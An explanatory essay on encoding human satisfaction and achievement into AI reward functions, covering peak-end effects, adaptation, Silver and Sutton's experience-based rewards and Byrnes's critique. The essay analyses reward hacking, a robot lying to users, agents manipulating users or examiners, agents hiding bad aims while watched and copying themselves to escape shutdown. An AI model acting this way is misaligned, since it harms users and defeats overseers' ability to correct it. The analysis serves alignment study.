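The circles show how people use numbers, but they can't show whether one housemate suffers more from the cold than the other. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle such a question. He later gave the example of a high-caste Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he was "ten times as capable" of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but saw no way to prove him wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he considered this a moral principle rather than a scientific finding. According to *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists came to associate utility with preferences instead of happiness, and "effectively gave up" on comparing feelings.

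In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how hard such comparisons are to avoid. Suppose that each member of a group has preferences that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and so does whoever decides for the group. Suppose also that the decision-maker is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the decision-maker must then be maximising a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

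$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so multiplying $u_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_1$ by 10 leaves every decision unchanged. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how one person's gains compare with another's.

Harsanyi thought people could compare different people's satisfaction by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. He argued that people are similar enough for such judgements to have factual content, and that psychologists can study the causes of their differences. This is how people normally decide that a stranger's broken leg hurts more than their own stubbed toe. The method is less convincing for smaller differences, and Harsanyi couldn't test the assumption of similarity.

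Robbins was probably right that surveys alone can't determine how much weight each person's ratings should get, but an agent that serves many people needs such weights. One option is to rescale each person's ratings so that their worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1. This gives someone who slightly prefers a warm room as much influence as someone whose health depends on it. Lambert and colleagues point out that developers usually train a single reward model on choices from many workers and don't always document how they combine those choices. By combining them, the developers also choose weights, perhaps without noticing.

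### The experience and the memory of it

A rating also depends on when someone gives it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels, and remembered utility, which is how a person later judges the whole episode. In a 1996 study, he and the physician Donald Redelmeier asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Afterwards, the patients rated the total pain. These ratings closely followed the pain at the worst moment and during the last few minutes, and had little to do with how long the procedure had taken.

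This pattern, the peak-end rule, implies that adding mild pain to the end of a procedure can make people remember it as less unpleasant. For example, a patient's pain might be 4, 8 and 8 over three minutes, and the doctor could then leave the camera still for two more minutes, with pain at 2.

| Procedure | Total pain | Average of worst and last minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 24 | 5 |

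In a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003, Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz gave half the patients a short extra period at the end with the camera almost still. These patients rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant than the others did, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9, and were somewhat more likely to return for another examination in later years. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an earlier experiment in which people held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, and on another occasion did the same and then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C. Of the 32 participants, 22 chose to repeat the longer version, which contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more.

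The rule has limits. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, memories of a demanding mental task also followed the peak and the end, but average discomfort helped predict them. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports that the effect weakens after some weeks. It also reports that the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicts how they later judge an ordinary day, and that they mostly ignore how the day ended. The two kinds of utility may therefore conflict less in daily life than in a clinic.

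When experienced and remembered comfort conflict, a reward for comfort should be based on what the patient feels during the procedure. An agent that maximised remembered comfort would learn to prolong painful procedures, and patients would have to endure the extra minutes. Memories still matter, because an unpleasant one can keep a patient from returning for an examination that might save her life. The designer can count willingness to return as a separate benefit and ask patients beforehand whether they would accept more pain for it.

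Comfort is only one of people's goals. Someone who has run a marathon may be glad of it for years despite hours of pain. People also knowingly choose options that they expect to make them less happy. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) cites research in which maximising happiness explained people's choices in only about 80% of cases. An agent whose reward counted every pleasant moment equally would probably advise against the marathon, so the reward also has to reflect the person's own judgement of what is worth the discomfort.

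### Getting used to better and worse conditions

Over longer periods, satisfaction ratings often return to where they were. Average life satisfaction in many rich countries has hardly changed over decades of economic growth, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox after the economist Richard Easterlin. Prati and Senik compare two explanations. One is the "hedonic treadmill", in which people may get used to better conditions, so their actual satisfaction returns to its old level. The other is what Prati and Senik call rescaling, in which people may stay more satisfied but rate their lives more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has also improved.

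Both explanations predict the same flat line, and no study has conclusively distinguished between them, but the difference matters when ratings are used as a reward. Suppose a care robot raises a patient's rating from 5 to 7, and a year later the rating is back at 5. If she has got used to the help, the lower reward is correct. If she now rates more strictly, the robot is still doing her as much good as when her rating was 7, and the reward no longer reflects that.

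Prati and Senik estimate rescaling by asking people to rate the past as well as the present. If someone answered 6 last year and answers 6 today, but now rates last year as 5, her life may have improved by a point on today's scale. After allowing for memory errors, they find a large rise in Americans' satisfaction between 1959 and 2008, although the ordinary ratings show none. Ukrainians gave similar average ratings in 2018 and 2023, but the corrected figures show that the Russian invasion greatly reduced their satisfaction, which is much easier to believe than no change.

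The correction assumes that people judge the past accurately enough. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), a study of more than 50,000 Europeans, Prati and Senik described the tendency to underrate past happiness as a memory bias. Their 2026 paper attributes much of the same tendency to rescaling. Most people said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed over time, so some rescaling probably happens, but Prati and Senik don't estimate how much of the flat trend it explains.

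An agent could also exploit this adaptation. If a patient compares each day with the recent past, a robot could get more reward by holding back some of its help at first and adding a little each month. If the treadmill explanation is right, she would at least enjoy the steady improvement. If only how she uses the rating scale changed, the robot would have raised her ratings by making most of the year worse for her.

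Low expectations can also make bad conditions look acceptable. Bond and Lang tested whether disabled and non-disabled people in Britain used a seven-point satisfaction scale in the same way. They concluded that the two groups used it differently, at least if satisfaction follows a bell curve or a skewed version of one. Disabled people seemed to need less satisfaction to choose the top answers. A system that directed help to the people with the lowest ratings might therefore miss some who needed it.

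### Feeling accomplished and accomplishing something

Psychologists mostly measure achievement by asking people about it. The PERMA-Profiler, a well-being questionnaire from 2016, has three questions on accomplishment, which ask how often people feel they are making progress towards their goals, how often they achieve the important ones, and how often they can handle their responsibilities. People answer each question with a number from 0 to 10, and the score is the average. Questionnaires based on self-determination theory, which treats competence as a basic psychological need, ask how far people agree that they feel capable at what they do. As with happiness ratings, the steps on these scales may not be equal, and different people may use the scales differently.

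Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 to evaluate mental health services, stays closer to what a person actually does. Before treatment starts, the patient and therapist write down five possible outcomes for each goal and score them from −2 to +2, where 0 is the outcome they expect. With $n$ equally important goals and scores $x_i$, the usual formula for the overall result is

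$$T = 50 + \frac{10\sum x_i}{\sqrt{0.7n + 0.3n^2}}$$

A patient with three goals who scores +1, 0 and +1 gets about 59, while one who does exactly as expected on every goal gets 50. This allows people with different goals to be scored on one scale. But the score depends on how ambitious the expected outcomes were, so an agent that helped set a patient's goals could raise their score by suggesting easy ones.

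Tests avoid asking people to judge themselves, but equal differences in scores may not reflect equal differences in achievement. Bond and Lang call it uncontroversial that test scores are ordinal measures of achievement. Suppose a tutoring program can raise a weak pupil's mark from 40 to 50 or a strong pupil's from 85 to 90. The first gain is twice as large in marks, and it is probably more valuable if the designer cares about how many pupils finish school, but the second may be more valuable if she cares about how many win a place at a selective university. Researchers sometimes anchor a test to a later outcome like these, and Bond and Lang warn that the choice of outcome may affect the conclusions. They also ask why one wouldn't measure that outcome directly; in tutoring, the reason is that it may be years away.

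People can also feel they have achieved more when they have achieved less. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared two ways of teaching physics students at Harvard. Some students heard a polished lecture while others worked through problems on the same material in groups, and they swapped for the next topic. Students scored higher on tests after working through the problems but felt they had learned less. The researchers suggested that students took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning. A tutor rewarded for how much its pupils felt they had learned would have switched to lectures.

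The opposite error is possible too, because people judge their achievements against their own standards. A researcher who expects to win prizes may feel she has failed after a career most of her colleagues would envy. Raising her score might require her to lower her ambitions rather than do better work, and she may not want that.

People value an achievement partly because they did it themselves, and even an accurate measure of results can miss this. A student whose assistant writes her essay may get a high mark and feel proud of it. A reward based on the mark, her pride or both would count this as a success, although she never learned to write the essay.

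## Attempts to build felt experience into a reward function

A designer who distrusts any single measure of satisfaction or achievement could combine several. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton, who formulated the reward hypothesis, propose basing an agent's reward on a mixture of measurements and letting the user's own reports adjust the mixture.

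Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement. An expert usually rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the assistant can't discover advice that works better than the expert expects. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens afterwards, such as changes in resting heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. They also count people's reports of their own experience as grounded, such as whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts.

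### A reward with two levels

Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness. The system would then work as follows:

1. A neural network, which serves as the reward function, reads her request and her sensor data, and combines her heart rate, sleep and steps into one number.
2. The assistant tries out advice and learns what raises that number over weeks or months.
3. From time to time, the user reports how satisfied she is.
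4. The system adjusts the reward function to make her more satisfied, and the assistant continues learning with the new version.

If $w$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function and $S$ for her reported satisfaction, the two levels are

$$\max_w S(\pi_w) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi J_w(\pi)$$

This has the same form as the general design problem, with reported satisfaction as the fitness function. The system automates the designer's trial and error, but any fault in the reports carries over into its results.

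Suppose the reward starts with 1 point for every extra thousand steps a day and 1 point for every extra hour of sleep.

| Advice | Extra steps (thousands) | Extra sleep (hours) | Reward, sleep weight 1 | Reward, sleep weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evening runs | 5 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| lunchtime walks | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The assistant recommends evening runs. The user gets tired and reports low satisfaction, so the system raises the weight on sleep to 4, and the assistant switches to lunchtime walks. A few reports have redirected months of learning from sensor data, which matters because people can't supply the millions of judgements that reinforcement learning often needs.

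### Fooled trackers and pressured users

Silver and Sutton offer this as a sketch and report no experiments. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but argues that the proposed rewards would make it dangerous.

One objection is that an agent could hack these rewards. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. Maximising even an accurate measurement could harm the user, since the agent could force her to exercise all day.

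Her reports don't solve this, because a sufficiently capable agent could threaten or manipulate her into saying she is satisfied. Silver suggested in a podcast interview that an agent could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, but Byrnes replies that it might find ways to force those signals too.

Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the weights helps. In the example above, a paint shaker that adds 50,000 steps a day earns 50 points whether the weight on sleep is 1 or 4. The system could ignore steps, but then the agent would gain from drugging the user to make her sleep. Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable weights and argues that if every setting is dangerous, a clever method of choosing between them would not protect against this.

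This argument is much stronger for an agent that can act freely in the world and plan for years than for an assistant that only sends text messages. Such an assistant can't drug anyone, and a user would notice a paint shaker. Many settings may therefore be safe enough for it, and the choice between them matters.

### Repair by trial and error

Silver and Sutton accept that a reward function may start out wrong, but argue that users and developers can often correct it gradually, for instance by changing the reward of a paperclip-making agent when people become concerned, long before it uses up the world's resources. People similarly change the goals they set for each other when they find someone gaming them. Silver and Sutton add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an agent's improvement. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents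 which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

Byrnes agrees that repair works now. When the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon, the researchers could stop it, change the reward and try again. But an agent that plans well enough will treat a likely correction as an obstacle. It might behave well while people are watching and copy itself to another computer before they can switch it off. Developers would then see fewer warnings as the danger increased. If 100 agents have bad aims and 10 of them hide it, repairing the other 90 removes every visible sign of trouble but leaves the 10 most dangerous agents unrepaired.

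A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that companies will have to solve reward hacking to build very capable agents, because an agent that fakes its results isn't useful. Byrnes answers that they could instead delay the reward until they are sure of the result. For example, if the task is to earn money, the owner can wait until the money is in the bank and she has checked where it came from. This could produce profitable agents without making them safe, since it works only until an agent can seize control of the reward. It also works badly for alignment research, where a wrong argument may convince people for years.

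Another commenter says the key factor is how capable agents are when repair stops working. If agents can already do reliable safety research by then, people will have had a good chance to find a better method.

Silver and Sutton's case therefore assumes that users notice harm and report it honestly before it becomes irreversible, and that the agent doesn't resist the change. Byrnes assumes that the agent gets nearly all its motives from reinforcement learning and plans far enough ahead to protect them. He thinks today's language models are less worrying because they get most of their habits from human writing.

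Current evidence gives each side some support. The low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that developers can still correct bad behaviour. But in Google's small training run, mentions of hacking fell while unmentioned hacks became more common, which is how developers might begin to lose the ability to correct it. Neither result comes from an agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe.

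Both men have since founded companies to build agents that learn from experience. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations of the world. The same reasoning would favour a reward function that keeps changing, but Byrnes's worry about who or what controls the changes would remain.

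### Faces, brain signals and pulse

Asking users how they feel is slow, so designers often measure performance instead. In *Learning 3D Navigation Protocols on Touch Interfaces with Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Debard, Dibangoye and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a touchscreen interface to satisfy its users. They called satisfaction "not easily measurable" and instead rewarded the interface for getting close to a set destination. A second agent, limited to realistic finger movements, simulated the user during training. They warned that high reward was necessary but not sufficient, and that only people could judge the result.

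In 2020 Yuchen Cui and colleagues, including Knox, tried to read people's reactions directly. They filmed people watching a simulated taxi that picked up passengers, hit roadblocks and crashed into parked cars. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care. The researchers trained a neural network to infer from the viewers' faces which events were good or bad. They then used live reactions to improve the taxi's driving, and applied the same network to people watching a robot sort objects.

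The training recordings came from fewer than 20 people, and the network learned to match their expressions to scores the researchers already knew. It therefore detected whether an event was good or bad for the viewer's pay, not just whether it was surprising, but this falls far short of measuring happiness in general. Facial expressions can also mislead. In a 2012 experiment by Ehsan Hoque and colleagues, about 90% of people smiled when a long online form lost the answers they had entered.

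Brain signals have a different weakness, which is that a program can misread them. When someone sees a machine make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic error signal within about half a second. In 2010, Ricardo Chavarriaga and José Millán used this signal to teach a simple agent to move a cursor towards a target. Six people watched the cursor, and whenever a move seemed to produce an error signal, the researchers made that move less likely. Their program distinguished correct moves from mistaken ones with an average accuracy of 63% for one kind and 76% for the other.

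If a fifth of the moves were mistakes, a program this accurate would flag more good moves than bad ones. Combining repeated readings improves accuracy. If each reading is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 11 readings is right about 92% of the time. That is enough to choose between left and right, but training an agent with thousands of possible actions this way would be slow.

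Repetition can't help if the signal measures the wrong thing. In 2007 Flavio Oliveira and colleagues found that unexpectedly good feedback could produce a response similar to the one produced by bad feedback, so the signal may partly reflect surprise. An agent trained to avoid triggering the signal could learn to be predictable, and people might stop reacting to a mistake the agent made every time.

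In a study first published in 2018, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor based a reward on the human pulse. When a person is tense, blood vessels in the fingers narrow, weakening the pulse there. McDuff and Kapoor recorded this response in four people driving a simulated car and trained a neural network to predict it from the view of the road. An agent that received the prediction as an extra reward learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning.

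Pulse gave useful early warning because tension rises before a crash, when an ordinary penalty would still be zero. But pulse measures arousal, which can be good or bad, so a frightened driver and one enjoying a fast bend may have similar readings. An agent rewarded only for keeping people calm would do best by leaving the car parked, so the designers still needed a separate reward for driving.

### Happiness as a prediction error

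These experiments raise the question of what a happiness signal should record. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rejected the view that happiness is simply reward. They were interested in the welfare of learning programs themselves, but set aside whether such programs feel anything.

Suppose a designer adds 5 to the reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return of every policy rises by 50, so the best policy stays the best by the same margin. Nothing has changed for the agent, yet if happiness were reward, it would now be 5 points happier at every step. (As with satisfaction ratings, this holds only if the agent can't affect how long the process lasts.)

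They propose that happiness is the difference between how things turn out and what the agent expected. If $\hat{V}(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$, its happiness after a step is

$$h_t = r_t + \gamma\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" defines an agent's happiness as the temporal difference error, which many learning algorithms already calculate to correct their estimates. The error includes changes in the reward the agent expects later. In one of the paper's examples, a calm plane passenger gets an unexpected drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink pleases her, but the news lowers her expectations for the future by much more, so she is unhappy overall.

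Under this definition, an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however good the environment is, because its good and bad luck cancel out. This resembles the hedonic treadmill, although Daswani and Leike acknowledge that it doesn't explain why some people are normally happier than others.

An agent can also be permanently "happy" if it never learns. Suppose the worst possible reward is −1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent always expects a return of −20. Its happiness is then $r_t - 18 + 20 = r_t + 2$, which is always at least 1. But the agent can't use its expectations to tell good actions from bad, because they are the same everywhere, and Daswani and Leike point out that it wouldn't act sensibly.

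### Testing the idea on people

Robb Rutledge and colleagues had published a model of human happiness in 2014, which Daswani and Leike compared with their own. In a smartphone game, 18,420 people made 30 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Rutledge and colleagues modelled the rating as

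$$H_t = w_0 + \sum_{j \le t}\gamma^{t-j}\left(w_1 C_j + w_2 E_j + w_3 P_j\right)$$

Here $C_j$ is the sure reward if the person chose it in round $j$, $E_j$ is the average value of the gamble if she chose that, and $P_j$ is the gamble's outcome minus its average. Recent rounds count most. The weights came from a similar experiment with brain scans and were 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expectations and 0.80 for surprises.

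In this model, looking forward to a good gamble makes people happier, but it also makes a given outcome more disappointing. For the same outcome, each extra point of expectation adds 0.35 to happiness and subtracts 0.80, for a net loss of 0.45.

Daswani and Leike tested three explanations on 17,658 of these people, after removing those whose ratings never changed.

| Prediction based on | Average correlation with reported happiness |
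|---|---|
| Daswani and Leike's prediction error | 0.56 |
| Rutledge and colleagues' model | 0.60 |
| recent winnings alone | 0.59 |

The test doesn't distinguish surprise from reward. The average round was worth only 5.5 points, but a player could gain or lose up to 220 in a single round, so a player who won a lot had nearly always won more than expected. To separate the two, researchers would need to test people who expect large rewards and receive exactly what they expect. The ratings also come from a short game, and may be a poor guide to satisfaction with a job or a marriage.

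### How to profit from low expectations

If pleasant surprises make people happy, a designer might use them as the reward. Suppose the person at the desk expects a cup of coffee worth 10 points to her, and the robot always brings one. It could bring the coffee without comment, or first tell her that the machine is probably broken, which would lower her expectation to 2.

| Robot's behaviour | Reaction to the message | Reaction to the coffee | Total |
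|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gives a false warning | −8 | +8 | 0 |

If the sensors record only her reaction to the coffee, the robot earns 8 points by lying. The coffee is the same whether or not it lies, but the lie disappoints her unnecessarily.

Recording every reaction removes this incentive. Daswani and Leike's formula is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with the person's expectation as the potential. The same cancellation therefore applies, and over $T$ steps the total is

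$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t h_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T\hat{V}(s_T) - \hat{V}(s_0)$$

The robot gains nothing from a false warning in the middle of the measurements, but it could still gain at either end. It would benefit if she expected very little before the measurements began, or if it left her with false hopes when they stopped. The result also depends on the sensors detecting every disappointment. If her expectations sink gradually overnight and the sensors miss it, the robot can be rewarded for her pleasant surprise the next morning without having been penalised for the decline.

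A sensor that responds only to pleasure creates a worse incentive. Suppose the robot brings coffee on alternate days, seemingly at random, and she learns to expect an average of 5 points. She gets a pleasant surprise of 5 every second day, so the robot averages 2.5 points a day. If it brought coffee every day, she would come to expect it and the robot would earn nothing, so the robot gets more reward for bringing her half as much coffee.

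### Agents that compare and get used to things

Getting used to good things may be useful even though it makes people less happy. Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan tested this with simulated agents in 2022. Their agents received a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$w_1 r + w_2(r - \text{expected reward}) + w_3(r - \text{aspiration})$$

The middle term makes the agent habituate, because a reward it has come to expect adds nothing. The last term compares each reward with a standard. If the standard is 8 and an option gives 5, the comparison is −3, so the agent has an incentive to look for something better.

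Agents with these additions collected more of the ordinary reward than standard agents in a wide range of environments, though they scored lower on the researchers' measure of happiness. Comparison encouraged them to explore, and habituation helped when rewards were rare or the environment changed. But when the aspiration was too high or many options were similar, agents with the additions kept searching and performed worse.

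These feelings, like the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiment, guide a limited learner towards an objective but are not the objective themselves. If human satisfaction works similarly, fading is part of its function, and an agent that tried to keep it permanently high would interfere with the signal people use to improve their lives. The simulations show that such a signal can be useful, but they don't show that human satisfaction evolved for this reason.

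### Competence and learning progress

Achievement may seem easier to encode, because a program can measure performance without asking how anyone feels. Researchers on curiosity in machines often reward an agent for competence, which is how reliably it reaches its goals, or for learning progress, which is how much it has recently improved. If $e$ is the size of the agent's prediction errors, learning progress is

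$$\text{progress} = e_{\text{earlier}} - e_{\text{now}}$$

Rewarding an agent for improving its predictions avoids a problem with rewarding it for surprise. An agent that seeks out whatever it can't predict may stare at television static, which never becomes predictable. In a 2018 study by Yuri Burda and colleagues, a screen showing random images in a simulated maze greatly slowed an agent that was rewarded for prediction errors. An agent rewarded for improvement would get no reward from static, because its prediction errors would never shrink.

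Rewarding an agent for learning progress, measured as the fall in its error, can encourage it to forget. Suppose the agent earns 8 points when its error falls from 10 to 2. If the designer counts only improvements, the agent can let its error rise back to 10 and earn another 8 points by relearning the same thing. Subtracting points when the error rises fixes this, because the total then depends only on the first and last errors, but the agent can still gain by starting with a higher error.

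Rewarding competence has the opposite weakness, because an agent that chooses its own goals can score 100% by repeating one it has already mastered. Rewarding improvement in competence removes the reward for repeating mastered goals, but again gives the agent an incentive to start badly.

The same problems arise when the reward depends on a user's achievement. Silver and Sutton suggest using exam results as the reward for an agent helping someone learn Spanish. Byrnes points out that a powerful agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. An ordinary tutoring program could drill the learner on past papers until they pass the exam without being able to speak Spanish.

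Rewarding the student's progress would stop the tutor from taking credit for what she already knew. Suppose she would score 60 at the start and 75 at the end, a gain of 15. If the tutor makes the first test confusing and she scores only 40, the measured gain is 35. An independent examiner could set both tests, but the tutor could still suggest that she needn't try hard on the first one.

Another approach rewards an assistant for what a person can do, whether or not she does it. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues tested a reward based on "empowerment", which measures how much someone's actions can influence what happens next. In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations she can reach. If a robot unlocks doors so that someone can reach 16 rooms instead of 8, her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4.

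The assistant doesn't need to know her goal, which avoids having to measure satisfaction. But the measure gives a room she will never enter as much weight as the one she needs. It may also discourage the assistant from helping her finish something, because finishing often closes off other options. To marry, publish a book or run a marathon, a person has to give up some of the things she could otherwise have done.
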